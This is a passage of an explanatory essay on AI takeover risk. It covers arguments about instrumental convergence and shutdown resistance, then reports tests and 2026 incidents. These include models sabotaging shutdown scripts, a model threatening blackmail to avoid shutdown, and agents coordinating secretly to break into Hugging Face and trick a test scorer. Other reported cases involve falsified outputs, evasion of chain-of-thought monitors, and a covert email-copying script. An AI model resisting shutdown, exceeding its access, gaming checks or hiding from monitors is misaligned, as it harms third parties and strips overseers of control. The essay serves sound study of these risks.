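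Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it might take an entirely different kind of technology and decades of work. The example of bacteria doesn't show that anyone can design something so small to do the work of a data centre, or how long it would take to find out. Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how much faster a far more intelligent system could discover new technology. Neither has direct evidence, because no such system exists. Cotra argues only that a very low probability is hard to justify.

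### How many people AI still needs

The number of people AI still needs may matter more than the date when it no longer needs anyone. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Lee agreed, but neither had calculated the number. An AI could not secretly threaten or bribe everyone who works in mining, energy, chip production, transport and construction, and many of them could stop work if they saw what was happening.

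If AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people to keep running, this protection would largely disappear. A small group of willing helpers or captives could maintain the machines, and the rest of humanity could no longer stop them by refusing to work. So cutting the number of necessary people from ten million to one thousand would matter far more to a would-be ruler, human or machine, than cutting it from one thousand to zero.

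The skills of those people matter too. A chip engineer with 20 years of tacit knowledge is hard to replace, and so has leverage when refusing to work. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which AI holds all the knowledge, and interchangeable, unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and do what it tells them. Lee thinks such a society could become possible at least ten years before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would not put up with it.

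Cotra and Lee disagree about how few people AI would need. Cotra finds it plausible that an AI population of reasonable size would need millions of robots but only thousands of people. Lee rejects this because the last 1 per cent of the work is spread across too many places, and he thinks a society of workers with earpieces would need tens of millions of people. He adds that if AI needed only a thousand bodies, humanoids that broke down every week would be good enough, because AI could keep repairing or replacing them. His point about repair costs is therefore strongest if AI needs very many bodies.

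Cotra would like someone to map the whole AI supply chain, from TSMC's factories to the power stations, and record what people and machines do at each step. Researchers could then estimate how many people could die without affecting the AI, and track that number from year to year. The number would depend on how large the AI population was and how long it had to last. A few data centres that only had to run for five years would need far fewer people than an AI industry that had to keep growing.

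### What would change their minds

If general-purpose robot software stopped improving over the next two or three years, Cotra would expect AI to take longer to become self-sufficient through robots. She also wants to know why robots lack good hands. The problem would be more serious if nobody knew how to build an excellent hand at any price than if engineers could build one for $100 million, because costs tend to fall with experience.

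Lee would change his mind if humanoids improved faster than he expects, especially in price and ease of repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would also change his mind, even if they were not very good. If other robots advanced quickly and companies still bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were keeping an essential role. Cotra wouldn't draw that conclusion, because she would count any machine that took over human tasks in the supply chain, whatever its shape.

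Humanoid robot shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, which by Lee's own test is some evidence for Cotra's view. But few of these robots do useful work yet, and shipment figures don't show how often they break down or how much repairs cost.

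## Why machines might seek control

AI systems that could manage without people might still do whatever people told them. A takeover would also require some AI system to act in ways that gain power over people or stop them from taking it back. In fiction the motive is usually hatred or ambition, as with Čapek's ringleader, who wants to be master. The main argument among researchers, which requires neither, is that power helps with almost any job and that a machine good enough at planning would find this out.

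### From a task to a reason for power

The argument starts with training. The score that developers use only stands in for what they want, so an AI system may learn to pursue something else. This mismatch between the goals a system acts on and those its developers or users intended is called misalignment. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives examples from simple systems. Engineers wanted one system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the red brick's height, so it learned to stand the red brick on end. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when it reached a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. A system has a "goal" in this sense if its actions keep steering towards some outcome and it finds another way when something blocks it, whether or not it feels anything.

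Very different goals call for some of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, unless its designers took special care. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the point about being switched off more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed Omohundro's idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He listed staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and gaining resources as instrumental goals, which a system seeks because they help with almost any final aim.

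Finally, the system has to be capable enough to discover these means and use them. Carlsmith (2021) describes a simple case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the arena. The hiders even locked up ramps they had no use for, because the seekers could use them to climb over walls. The experimenters were not trying to discourage any of this, and it isn't clear how much planning the players did. The experiment is good evidence that a learning system will take control of things that help it win, but we can infer little from it about what such a system would do if people objected.

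### The arithmetic of an off switch

Suppose that a system's only aim is to finish a task. If it stays on, it succeeds with probability 0.9. There is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will shut it down first, in which case it fails. It can leave the switch alone or disable it:

$$\text{leave the switch: } 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72 \qquad\qquad \text{disable the switch: } 0.90$$

If a finished task is worth 1, disabling the switch gains the system 0.18. It will therefore resist shutdown unless the penalty for interfering exceeds 0.18. The gain is the chance of shutdown multiplied by the chance of success. If the chance of shutdown were 1 per cent, the gain would be 0.009, and a very small penalty would protect the switch.

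This result depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. It assumes that the system's only goal is its task and that the system gives no weight to avoiding tampering for its own sake. It also assumes that the system learns nothing from people's wish to stop it, and that it can reach the switch and includes doing so among the options it evaluates.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result in 2024. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button, while an agent that prefers what would happen after shutdown will press the button itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, focuses on the condition that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button as long as everything else stays the same. He gives the example of his dog, which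 prefers to eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. An AI system that cared about people's wishes could likewise prefer to stay on in general but prefer to shut down when somebody asked it to.

A request to stop also carries information. Suppose that the system cares about harm as well as its task, and that an order to shut down convinces it that there is a 20 per cent chance that carrying on would do serious harm. If that harm counts for −5, disabling the switch is now worth

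$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times (-5) = -0.28$$

Shutting down is worth zero, so the system shuts down, but only if it cares about the harm. Thorstad replies that one can't assume it would be indifferent to catastrophe. He writes that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me." He is right that the calculation can't show that a system would be indifferent, but it can't show that a trained system would care either. Experiments in which some real models resisted shutdown are more direct evidence.

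### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove that the attraction of power doesn't depend on human-like instincts. They used Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of a player moving between a limited number of situations, or states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the player tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well a perfect player could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

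$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the player can collect starting from *s* when the reward function is *R*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for *s*, because the player is already there and can't change it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. $\mathbb{E}_R$ is the average over reward functions.

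Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A player that has shut down stays in one state forever, so the power of that state is 1/2, the average of one such number. A player in a room with two states can stay in either and will choose the better one. The larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so the room gives the player more power than shutdown does.

Turner and colleagues proved that, in environments with certain symmetries, states with more options have more power, and that keeping options open is the best policy for most reward functions. They define "most" in an unusual way, by taking any reward function, shuffling which states get which rewards, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice. For example, imagine a far-sighted player who must end up in shutdown, room A or room B, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the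 highest reward in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the player does better by avoiding it. If there were a thousand rooms, all with different rewards, shutdown would be best in only one case out of 1,001.

The proof does not assume that machines fear death or want to dominate, which answers the objection that the worry comes entirely from treating machines as people. But it applies to perfect players in finite worlds, and trained systems are not perfect players. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that developers try to choose good reward functions rather than random ones. They only conjecture that the best policies would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power takes it away from others. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that Turner has since argued that trained systems do not optimise reward.

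Thorstad's most effective objection is a thought experiment that he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the system only counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then solve the problem by offering every dangerous AI system a Dreamland. This sounds absurd because an intelligent system would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. The number of states is therefore a poor guide to what a system will do, but the argument that it will avoid shutdown relied on counting them.

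In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to connect the theorem to training. They assumed that training determines what a system values in the situations it has met, and that every pattern of values in new situations is equally likely. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to continue, most of these patterns favour continuing. Thorstad objects that what is learned in some situations also shapes behaviour in new ones. Someone who has learned not to steal goats will probably not steal an unattended albino snake, even if nobody mentioned snakes when teaching them. The chest-and-key system shows that training can carry over badly, but that is very different from having random values.

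#### Useful things that nobody pursues

A system may not seek power even if power would help it. Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control. The theorem supports the first claim, but a takeover requires the third. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

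In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the argument by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asking what she would probably choose. For any two options with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. When she has more options, she is slightly biased towards acts that leave less to chance. In one of Gallow's examples with three options, she has a 38 per cent probability of choosing the act that leaves least to chance and a 29 per cent probability of choosing the one that leaves most. She is also slightly biased towards keeping her present desires and towards having more choices later.

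Gallow finds no similar bias towards survival, resources or technology. If Sia were a very disruptive agent, staying alive might leave more to chance than dying. If she only wanted to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay her. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* goes further than Gallow on one point, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

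Gallow's result is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody expects developers to pick an AI system's desires at random. They will train systems to finish difficult projects, and money, computing power and time are much more useful for those than for fetching milk. The same point makes Turner's theorem less alarming, because developers will also train systems to respect people's wishes. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for many goals, but points out that in many situations no option clearly offers more power than the others, so the idea predicts nothing there. The danger a system poses therefore depends mainly on what its training has taught it to value.

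### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith split the argument into a series of claims about what will happen by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column gives the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
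| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
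| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

Small changes to the individual probabilities greatly affect the result. If each of the first five is ten percentage points higher, the result is 12 per cent. If each is ten points lower, it is under 2 per cent. Someone who considers the first two premises certain gets about 10 per cent from the other four. The second premise looks more likely to be true than it did in 2021, since companies are now building AI agents for tasks that take people days.

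Critics of this method say that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give too low a number. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so the more steps an argument has, the less likely its conclusion seems. Six steps at 80 per cent each give 26 per cent. If someone splits each step in two and gives every new step 80 per cent, the result falls to 7 per cent, although nothing about the world has changed. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

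Carlsmith discusses this problem and two others. People may treat the steps as more independent than they are, because it is hard to imagine what one would believe after learning that all the earlier premises were true. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises is false. For instance, scientists might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. For this reason he would add a percentage point or two to the product. He replies that putting everything into one step can hide how many things have to go wrong. He adds that his own estimate could be biased upward, because most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

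The chain of premises is more useful for locating disagreements than for producing an overall estimate. Thorstad and Carlsmith could agree on the first two premises and still reach very different estimates, because Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments support the third and fourth.

### Competition and the gorillas

A system might also seek influence because systems that gain influence are more likely to spread. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection works wherever things vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates, even without genes. Companies and armies will copy the AI systems that help them beat their rivals and drop the others. Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive when that helps them and make themselves hard to remove. Butler and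 Warwick made earlier versions of this argument, but Hendrycks can apply it to existing AI companies.

A small advantage can make one kind of AI system common if the advantage lasts. Suppose that one AI system in a hundred is good at making its users depend on it, and that the number of such systems therefore grows 10 per cent faster each month than the number of their rivals. After four years, they would make up about half of the total, even if nobody, including the systems themselves, intended this.

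But people do much of the selecting, and they can select for obedience. Breeding has made most dogs easier to live with than the wolves they descend from. Buyers would have good reason to reject an AI system that visibly grabbed money or ignored orders. Hendrycks's argument is strongest where buyers can't see the trait that is spreading, or where a company believes a cautious choice would ruin it. In those cases, an AI system that has become hard to replace could look like a very successful product.

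The gorilla comparison doesn't specify a motive for machines to seek control. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Russell and others attribute this to human intelligence and conclude that creating something more intelligent than ourselves could put us in the gorillas' position. People could harm gorillas without hating them, just by clearing forest for farmland.

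Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. An uneducated person alone in the wild might do worse than a chimpanzee, so human power depends heavily on culture and technology as well as individual brains. The most important difference is that chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved, whereas people train AI systems and can test them before use. The comparison is a reason to be careful about building more capable minds, but it can't show what those minds would do, because the people building them have some influence over that.

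### Why machines might not want power

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think that people who fear a takeover mistakenly attribute human ambition to intelligence, when it came from an evolutionary history that machines don't share. Intelligence is the ability to find ways to achieve a goal, and having it doesn't make conquest the goal. Pinker denies that "intelligent agents must turn into ruthless conquistadors", and cites women as a highly intelligent group that lacks this tendency. LeCun has made a similar argument with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador.

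This is a good reply to *R.U.R.*, but it doesn't answer Russell's point about the coffee. A machine can avoid shutdown because it has a job to finish, even if it doesn't care about survival or status for their own sake. Carlsmith adds that people who seem to lack ambition may think that gaining power takes too much effort. Most of them won't spend years trying to build a billion-dollar company, but they would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An AI system with far greater abilities might be able to gain power as easily as they could pick up that cheque. Gallow rejects this because a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say how serious the drawbacks of seeking power would be for a machine without knowing its desires. He is right in principle, but greater ability would at least reduce the time and the risk of failure, which matter for most large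 projects.

A stronger version of the evolutionary objection is that natural selection often rewarded the pursuit of power, while developers can punish it during training. If they do this thoroughly, they may produce systems that plan well but never consider seizing power. Carlsmith accepts that this might be fairly easy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains how such training could fail. Seeking power often produces useful results, which earn rewards. If developers punish only the cases they notice, they may teach a system to seek power discreetly, or only when nobody is watching closely.

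#### Assistants without lasting goals

A chatbot that translates a letter doesn't appear to want anything afterwards. Many people therefore expect advanced AI to remain a collection of tools and assistants that do what somebody asks and then stop. Gallow wonders why a machine would need desires to play chess or direct air traffic. Carlsmith estimated a 20 per cent chance that people would have no strong incentive to build systems that plan and understand power, partly because specialised tools might do the same work.

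Thorstad adds that modern assistants understand what people mean. Russell had imagined an AI system that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave tumours to everyone alive so that it could test drugs faster. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it on moral grounds. A badly worded instruction would not lead a system like that to kill people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. A very capable AI system would know that its developers disapproved of its plans, but might not care. They also expect training to produce something like wants, even if nobody intends it to. To finish long, difficult tasks, a system has to keep pursuing its goal and get around obstacles, and training strengthens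 whatever makes it do so. The system may end up pursuing strange goals, much as people evolved to like sweet food because sugar contains energy, then invented sweeteners that contain almost none.

The argument about persistence is convincing. Customers want AI agents that keep working when they meet obstacles, and an agent that works for a week has to keep the same goal for that week. But the goal doesn't have to last any longer. An agent that must deliver a report on Friday could gain from extra computing power or from avoiding an interruption on Wednesday, but a plan to control the world's power stations in ten years wouldn't help it. A takeover on that scale would require a system with goals that outlast its tasks, or many copies that share such a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons why training might produce such goals, but not why it must.

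#### Fixing faults as they appear

Engineers seldom get a machine right the first time, so they build it, watch it fail, and improve it. If AI systems began to seek power, the early attempts would probably be clumsy, because those systems would be less capable than later ones. Companies would have good reason to fix the problem, since customers don't want a product that works against them. Governments could step in after the first serious accident. Thorstad thinks that training on a wider range of situations also makes strange goals less likely, and that none of the known examples comes close to the misalignment a takeover would require. Carlsmith expects many warnings before any trillion-dollar disaster, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. This is one reason he gave his fourth premise only 65 per cent.

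Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this method works only while people survive their mistakes. Developers can study an AI system as much as they like before it is able to overpower them. But the test that matters comes afterwards, when the system has options it never had in the laboratory and nobody can try again after a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't call back for repairs after launch.

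The comparison fits if AI systems become able to take over quickly, or if one system gets there far ahead of all the others. If abilities rise more gradually, many systems will be able to do some damage but not take over, and developers will learn a good deal from their failures about what the next ones might do. Cotra and Lee's guess that AI still needs tens of millions of people suggests that developers have some time to learn this way, although Cotra thinks AI could take control before it stops needing people. Developers must also notice faults to correct them, and they won't find any in a system that behaves well only because it has worked out that it is being tested.

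## Tests and incidents in which AI systems resisted or exceeded human control

Researchers can now draw on tests and real incidents, as well as theory, to learn how AI systems behave when people try to stop or confine them. In laboratory tests, some language models sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish a task. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in breaking into another company's systems. In nearly all of these cases, the systems were pursuing tasks that people had set, and nobody has yet shown that an AI system has lasting aims of its own.

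### Models that disabled a shutdown script

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. The researchers work with Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Each model had to solve a short list of maths problems, running a small program to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a script that shut the machine down. The model could make the request and leave the job unfinished, or interfere with the script and carry on. A trial counted as resistance if the model managed to answer further problems.

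OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. Thorstad discusses the experiment in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* and finds the result unsurprising, because the models had been told to complete a task and nothing indicated that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

The results are more troubling for trials in which the user's message told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the message added that the instruction applied even if the task was unfinished. It fell to 2 per cent only when the message said that the instruction took priority over every other instruction.

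Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, a text that the model receives before the user's first message, than when it was in the user's message. Developers usually put standing rules in the system prompt. Across all the versions with an explicit instruction not to interfere, the highest rate of resistance was 97 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 96 to 98 per cent).

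### Unclear orders or a wish to survive

A team at Google DeepMind built a similar test and read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it worked. Their write-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, uses a stricter measure than Palisade's. They counted the model as compliant only if it immediately asked for the next problem, so even looking through the files first was a failure.

| What the model was told | Trials in which Gemini complied at once |
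|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing beforehand, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 trials. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in at least 500 trials. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, it always wrote that it had to finish its task or save its progress. In 89 per cent of those failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

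BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small independent check by a course participant. o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 trials with Palisade's wording, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's own, larger sample. It never resisted with DeepMind's wording.

A perfect score in a test doesn't prove that a model will always comply. If the true rate of failure is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is still 5 per cent when

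$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.003$$

The true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. The DeepMind team doesn't claim that its wording would work everywhere. Palisade's attempts at a clear instruction worked less well, even in DeepMind's version of the test, so a developer could easily write a rule that looks clear but isn't clear enough.

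The last row of the table is the best evidence about motive. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini resisted only when a shutdown would have stopped them from finishing the task. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have had just as much reason to resist after finishing. Google DeepMind concludes that the test shows a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions, but gives no strong evidence of a model pursuing its own agenda.

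A critic who commented on the write-up thinks this misses the point, because the theory of instrumental goals never relied on a survival instinct. In the critic's view, the models identified shutdown as an obstacle to their task but gave explicit instructions more weight, and developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. One reply was that the test is evidence only about avoiding shutdown to finish a particular job, not about a general tendency to avoid it. The reply is right about what the test measured, but the critic is right that avoiding shutdown to finish one job can also do harm if the job is large and the model has a lot of access.

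Thorstad gives four reasons why we can learn little about catastrophe from these data. The task involved no serious harm, it was the only task tested, clearer instructions removed the behaviour, and most of the remaining resistance came from one model, Grok 4. His first reason is the strongest, because a model that ignores a shutdown to finish some sums might still obey one that would prevent a disaster. The fourth applies only when the user told the models to allow the shutdown, since without that instruction o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. He was writing in June 2026, a month before AI agents at OpenAI got around human controls in a very different setting.

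Other tests have used fictional workplace scenarios. In one that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study from April 2026 in which models defied orders and deceived users when told to delete another model. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal* (2026) suggests a mundane explanation, that models trained not to cause harm may have extended that rule to a working AI "partner".

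### The robot dog and the red button

Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a shutdown test in which a language model had to patrol a room by controlling a robot dog. The model received pictures from the dog's camera and sent back movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action. In some trials in which the model saw a person press the button, it took steps to keep the robot running, such as changing the code that handled shutdown.

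The robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and in 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but did not eliminate it. The result from only ten real trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the real dog may have resisted as often as the simulated one.

The robot test shows that the behaviour isn't limited to maths exercises with a typed warning. The model connected a person's hand on a button with the end of its patrol. Mistakes are also more serious when a model controls a body, because they can cause injuries that, unlike a bad sentence on a screen, can't be undone. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the same movement can fill a mug or scald a child's hand.

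The experiment adds much less to what is known about motive, because a model was again interrupted in the middle of a task. The resistance Palisade describes was also a software edit, which a model without a body could have made. It worked because the button sent its signal through a program the model could change. If the button had cut power from the battery, editing the code would have achieved nothing, which is the reason for emergency stops that don't depend on the AI.

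### The break-in at Hugging Face

Researchers had set up the conflict in these tests on purpose, but the events of July 2026 began as a routine measurement of how well OpenAI's models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, virtual computers cut off from the internet and each other.

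OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training runs in May. Agents that had no permission to communicate began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. They also used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. At the start of July, the agents' traffic knocked the server offline, and staff rebuilt it, accidentally erasing the notes. Those in charge of the repair didn't know that the notes had served as a message board, and they let the hacking tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

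By 8 July there was a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that used it over the next five days, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. The agents on the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments, but they sometimes got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop.

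About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. From 13 to 19 July, agents targeted OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked it to its own agents.

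Stuart Russell counts this among "significant loss of control events", according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. It doesn't meet the stricter definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, because OpenAI could stop the runs once it knew about them. But the new message board had been operating for 11 days by then, and OpenAI's ability to stop the runs was no use until it knew they needed stopping.

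### What investigators concluded about motive

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works. Because there was so much material, they used AI systems for much of the reading, though they describe these systems as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope of the inquiry, which excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

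METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had gone there to look for answers to the test. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden string for any task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the string. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

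Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says that its agents rarely gave up and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. Cheating by probing the surrounding computer systems had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. Training then reinforced this habit, which OpenAI thinks may have helped cause the attack.

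METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, so misunderstood instructions can't fully explain what happened. The agents joined because the attack seemed useful and because they tended to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and stopped. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and resumed. A few agents refused, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

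Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would let the others learn something about the scorer. OpenAI adds that some stopped thinking about their own task and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the "swarm" later. This looks a lot like the pursuit of instrumental goals. However, the group was still trying to pass a test that people had given its members, and the agents' reasoning kept returning to the scorer.

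At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained output that agents had falsified. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials of the technique, though it can't rule out having missed subtler ones. The reasoning around them was about fooling the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in a summary of the same title that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. In one of the worst examples, an agent submitted a harmful software change with a misleading description.

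These conclusions rely heavily on what the agents wrote to themselves, which may not be the true cause of what they did. But the written reasoning fits their behaviour, since they spent days trying to defeat a scorer and did little that would have served any other purpose. OpenAI also blames itself. The agents ran without the safeguards in its public products, and in a later test its normal ChatGPT set-up reduced the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it worked this out knowing what to look for.

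### Anthropic's incidents and the pauses at OpenAI

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports three incidents and explains that, in some cases, faulty settings had given the models internet access although they had been told they were in a simulation. One model, Opus 4.7, was looking for a fictional company and found a real business with a similar name. It downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed, and an internal research model got into unrelated accounts before stopping. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read somebody's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

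Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than OpenAI's because the instructions described the real companies as imaginary. The main fault for those attacks lies with the people who set up the tests. But real companies were still attacked, and a system that can't tell a real target from a practice one is dangerous whatever its goals are.

OpenAI responded to the July attack by pausing some training of its latest models and delaying its largest planned training run. On 20 September a research model in training got around the company's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a central "Control Room", which it says can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is built into the system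 that runs the models, so it doesn't rely on each job's own shutdown procedure.

Later in September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to OpenAI's safety document, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. This matters because investigators relied on chain-of-thought text in July.

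#### October and November 2026

*Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a recent case in which an OpenAI agent was writing a document about health and fitness during a training run on 17 October. When the agent's working memory filled up, the system replaced the record of its work with a summary, as it routinely does. Although the summary was accurate, the agent then began searching for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It went on to prepare scripts that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised address. It never ran them, and OpenAI's monitoring caught the case. OpenAI suspects the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the texts they read, but isn't sure.

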